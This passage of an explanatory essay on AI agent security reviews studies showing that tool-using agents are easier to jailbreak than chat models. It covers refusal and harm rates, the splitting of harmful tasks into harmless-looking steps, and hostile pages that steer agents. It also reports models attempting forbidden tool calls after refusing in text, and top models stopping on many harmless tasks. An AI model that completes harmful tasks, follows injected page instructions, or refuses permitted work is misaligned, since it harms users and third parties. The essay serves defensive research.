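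The calculation assumes that hostile pages succeed or fail independently of each other, which is often untrue of real pages. Suppose 8.5% of hostile texts always work on a given model and the rest never do. An agent that reads 20 copies of one text then has an 8.5% chance of obeying it, because the other 19 copies don't raise the chance. Copies are common. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their search of the web.

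The competition's rates are also poor estimates of p for an ordinary web page. They may be too high, because participants knew more than a page's author would, or too low, because they include failed drafts. When the organizers reran only attacks that had already worked on some model, Opus 4.5's rate was 2.5% instead of 0.5%. Over 20 pages, that raises the chance of at least one successful attack from about 10% to about 40%.

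The formula also does not estimate how long an agent would take to encounter 20 hostile pages. Khodayari and colleagues found about one hostile address in every 124,000 in a public archive of the web. At that rate, an agent would have to read roughly 2.5 million random pages to encounter 20. A targeted attack on popular search results could reduce that number considerably. The 10% and 83% figures therefore illustrate how small risks add up and do not forecast what will happen to any user.

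### Whether agents are easier to jailbreak

AgentHarm gave early evidence that they are. Its 110 basic tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, each require several tool calls, and variations bring the total to 440. The tools are simulated, so nothing happens outside the test. The main result is a harm score, which differs from a success rate because it gives partial credit for completed steps.

In 2024, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the tasks and had a harm score of 48.4%. A fixed jailbreak text, adapted from one for chat models, lowered its refusals to 13.6% and raised its harm score to 72.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7%. The jailbreak did not make the agents noticeably less competent. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as on harmless versions. An independent leaderboard, *AgentHarm Benchmark*, later reported a similar harm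 score of 46.6% for a newer version of GPT-4o without a jailbreak.

To compare agents with chat models, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks so that the model could answer without tools.

| Model | Agent, plain request | Chat, plain request | Agent, with jailbreak | Chat, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
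| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

*Share of harmful requests refused.*

Agents refused less often in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which refused more often as an agent when the researchers used the jailbreak. The rewriting changed both the request and whether the model had tools, so this comparison isolates the effect of tools less well than those that give a model the same request with and without search.

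Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEARENA*, tested agents on working copies of four kinds of website, including a forum and an online shop. They gave the agents 250 harmful tasks, such as posting misinformation, and 250 harmless tasks that required similar skills. Human graders reviewed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actions on the 150 harmful tasks that people had written. It refused 18.8% of these tasks at once and another 45.1% after it had taken some action. It tried and failed at 29.9% and completed 6.2%.

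Forty-nine tasks that the model had refused all succeeded within three tries once each was broken into harmless-looking steps. A model that sees only the next step has less reason to refuse, and web tasks divide naturally into steps.

SafeArena's completion rates depend on how they are measured. GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks according to the paper's abstract, but 22.8% according to its conclusion. The higher figure apparently comes from an AI judge and the lower one from automatic checks of the websites. GPT-4o completed the most harmful tasks by the judge's figures, but Alibaba's Qwen-2-VL completed the most by the automatic checks.

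SafeArena has no chat condition, so its results alone can't show that agents are easier to jailbreak than chat models. Yu and colleagues gave its harmful tasks to GPT-4o-mini, which refused 75% in chat and 57% with web search. In Tur and colleagues' tests, the same model refused 30% as a browsing agent. This decline is consistent with agents being easier to jailbreak, but the 30% figure comes from a different study with a different judge.

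Newer tests still find a gap between what models say and what they do with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) put two models through 1,500 simulated financial scenarios with fixed rules. Neither model broke a rule when limited to text, but violation rates reached 85% once the models could carry out transactions, even though nobody had tried to jailbreak them. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields and found that they sometimes refused a request in text but attempted the forbidden tool call anyway. This still happened 219 times when the instructions stressed safety.

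The gap may depend on whether the user states the harm openly. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where the danger was visible only on the screen. When the researchers added one sentence about the danger to the user's request, harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% for the general-purpose models. A jailbreaker who states the harm is therefore more likely to be refused than one who leaves it for the agent to discover.

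The best commercial models rarely did harm in the SEAM tests, but they also finished less of the work. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8% to 32.5% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort took the harmful action only 0.2% of the time, mainly because it ran out of allowed steps in 93% of its runs at that setting.

There is good evidence that tools made models of 2024 and 2025 easier to misuse, but the evidence for the newest models is mixed. In Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests, no scaffold increased GPT-6 Luna's compliance with direct requests, though every scaffold helped an attacker who kept rewording them. Until a particular agent has been tested, it is reasonable to expect it to be easier to misuse than its underlying model.

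### One problem or two

One reason to treat jailbreaks and hostile pages as the same problem is that both steer a model through text. Techniques also carry over. The jailbreak in AgentHarm was developed for chat models and needed only small changes to work on agents, and adaptive attacks have broken published defenses against both jailbreaks and injections. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, found that about two in five attacks on agents either work unchanged on plain models or are stronger versions of attacks that do. About half exploit features that only agents have.

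If jailbreaks and prompt injection exploit the same weakness, a model that became much better at judging why someone wants something might resist both. It could doubt a user's cover story and a web page's false claim for similar reasons.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks need separate defenses because a model can fully resist one and remain vulnerable to the other. A model that never obeys commands in web pages could still help a user who asks how to track an ex-partner, because the request comes from someone it is supposed to obey. A model that refuses every harmful request could still mark an important email as read when a web page tells it to, because marking email as read is a normal thing to do.

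Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 also suggest that resisting injection and refusing harmful requests are at least partly separate abilities. The model was the company's most robust yet on an external test of indirect injection, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It refused malicious coding and computer tasks at about the same rate as those models. These results are weak evidence about the cause, since the tests differ and developers can train for each one separately.

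Mia and colleagues combine the two views by separating where an attack enters from what it tries to achieve. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets the system to break an explicit safety policy. A page with instructions for an agent to write threats would qualify, but one with instructions to recommend a worse purifier normally would not.

This distinction also helps a developer choose guardrails. An agent could refuse the page's instruction to write threats either because it doesn't take instructions from pages or because it won't write threats for anyone. Only the first reason applies to the purifier, and when the user asks for the threats, the agent has only the second reason to refuse.
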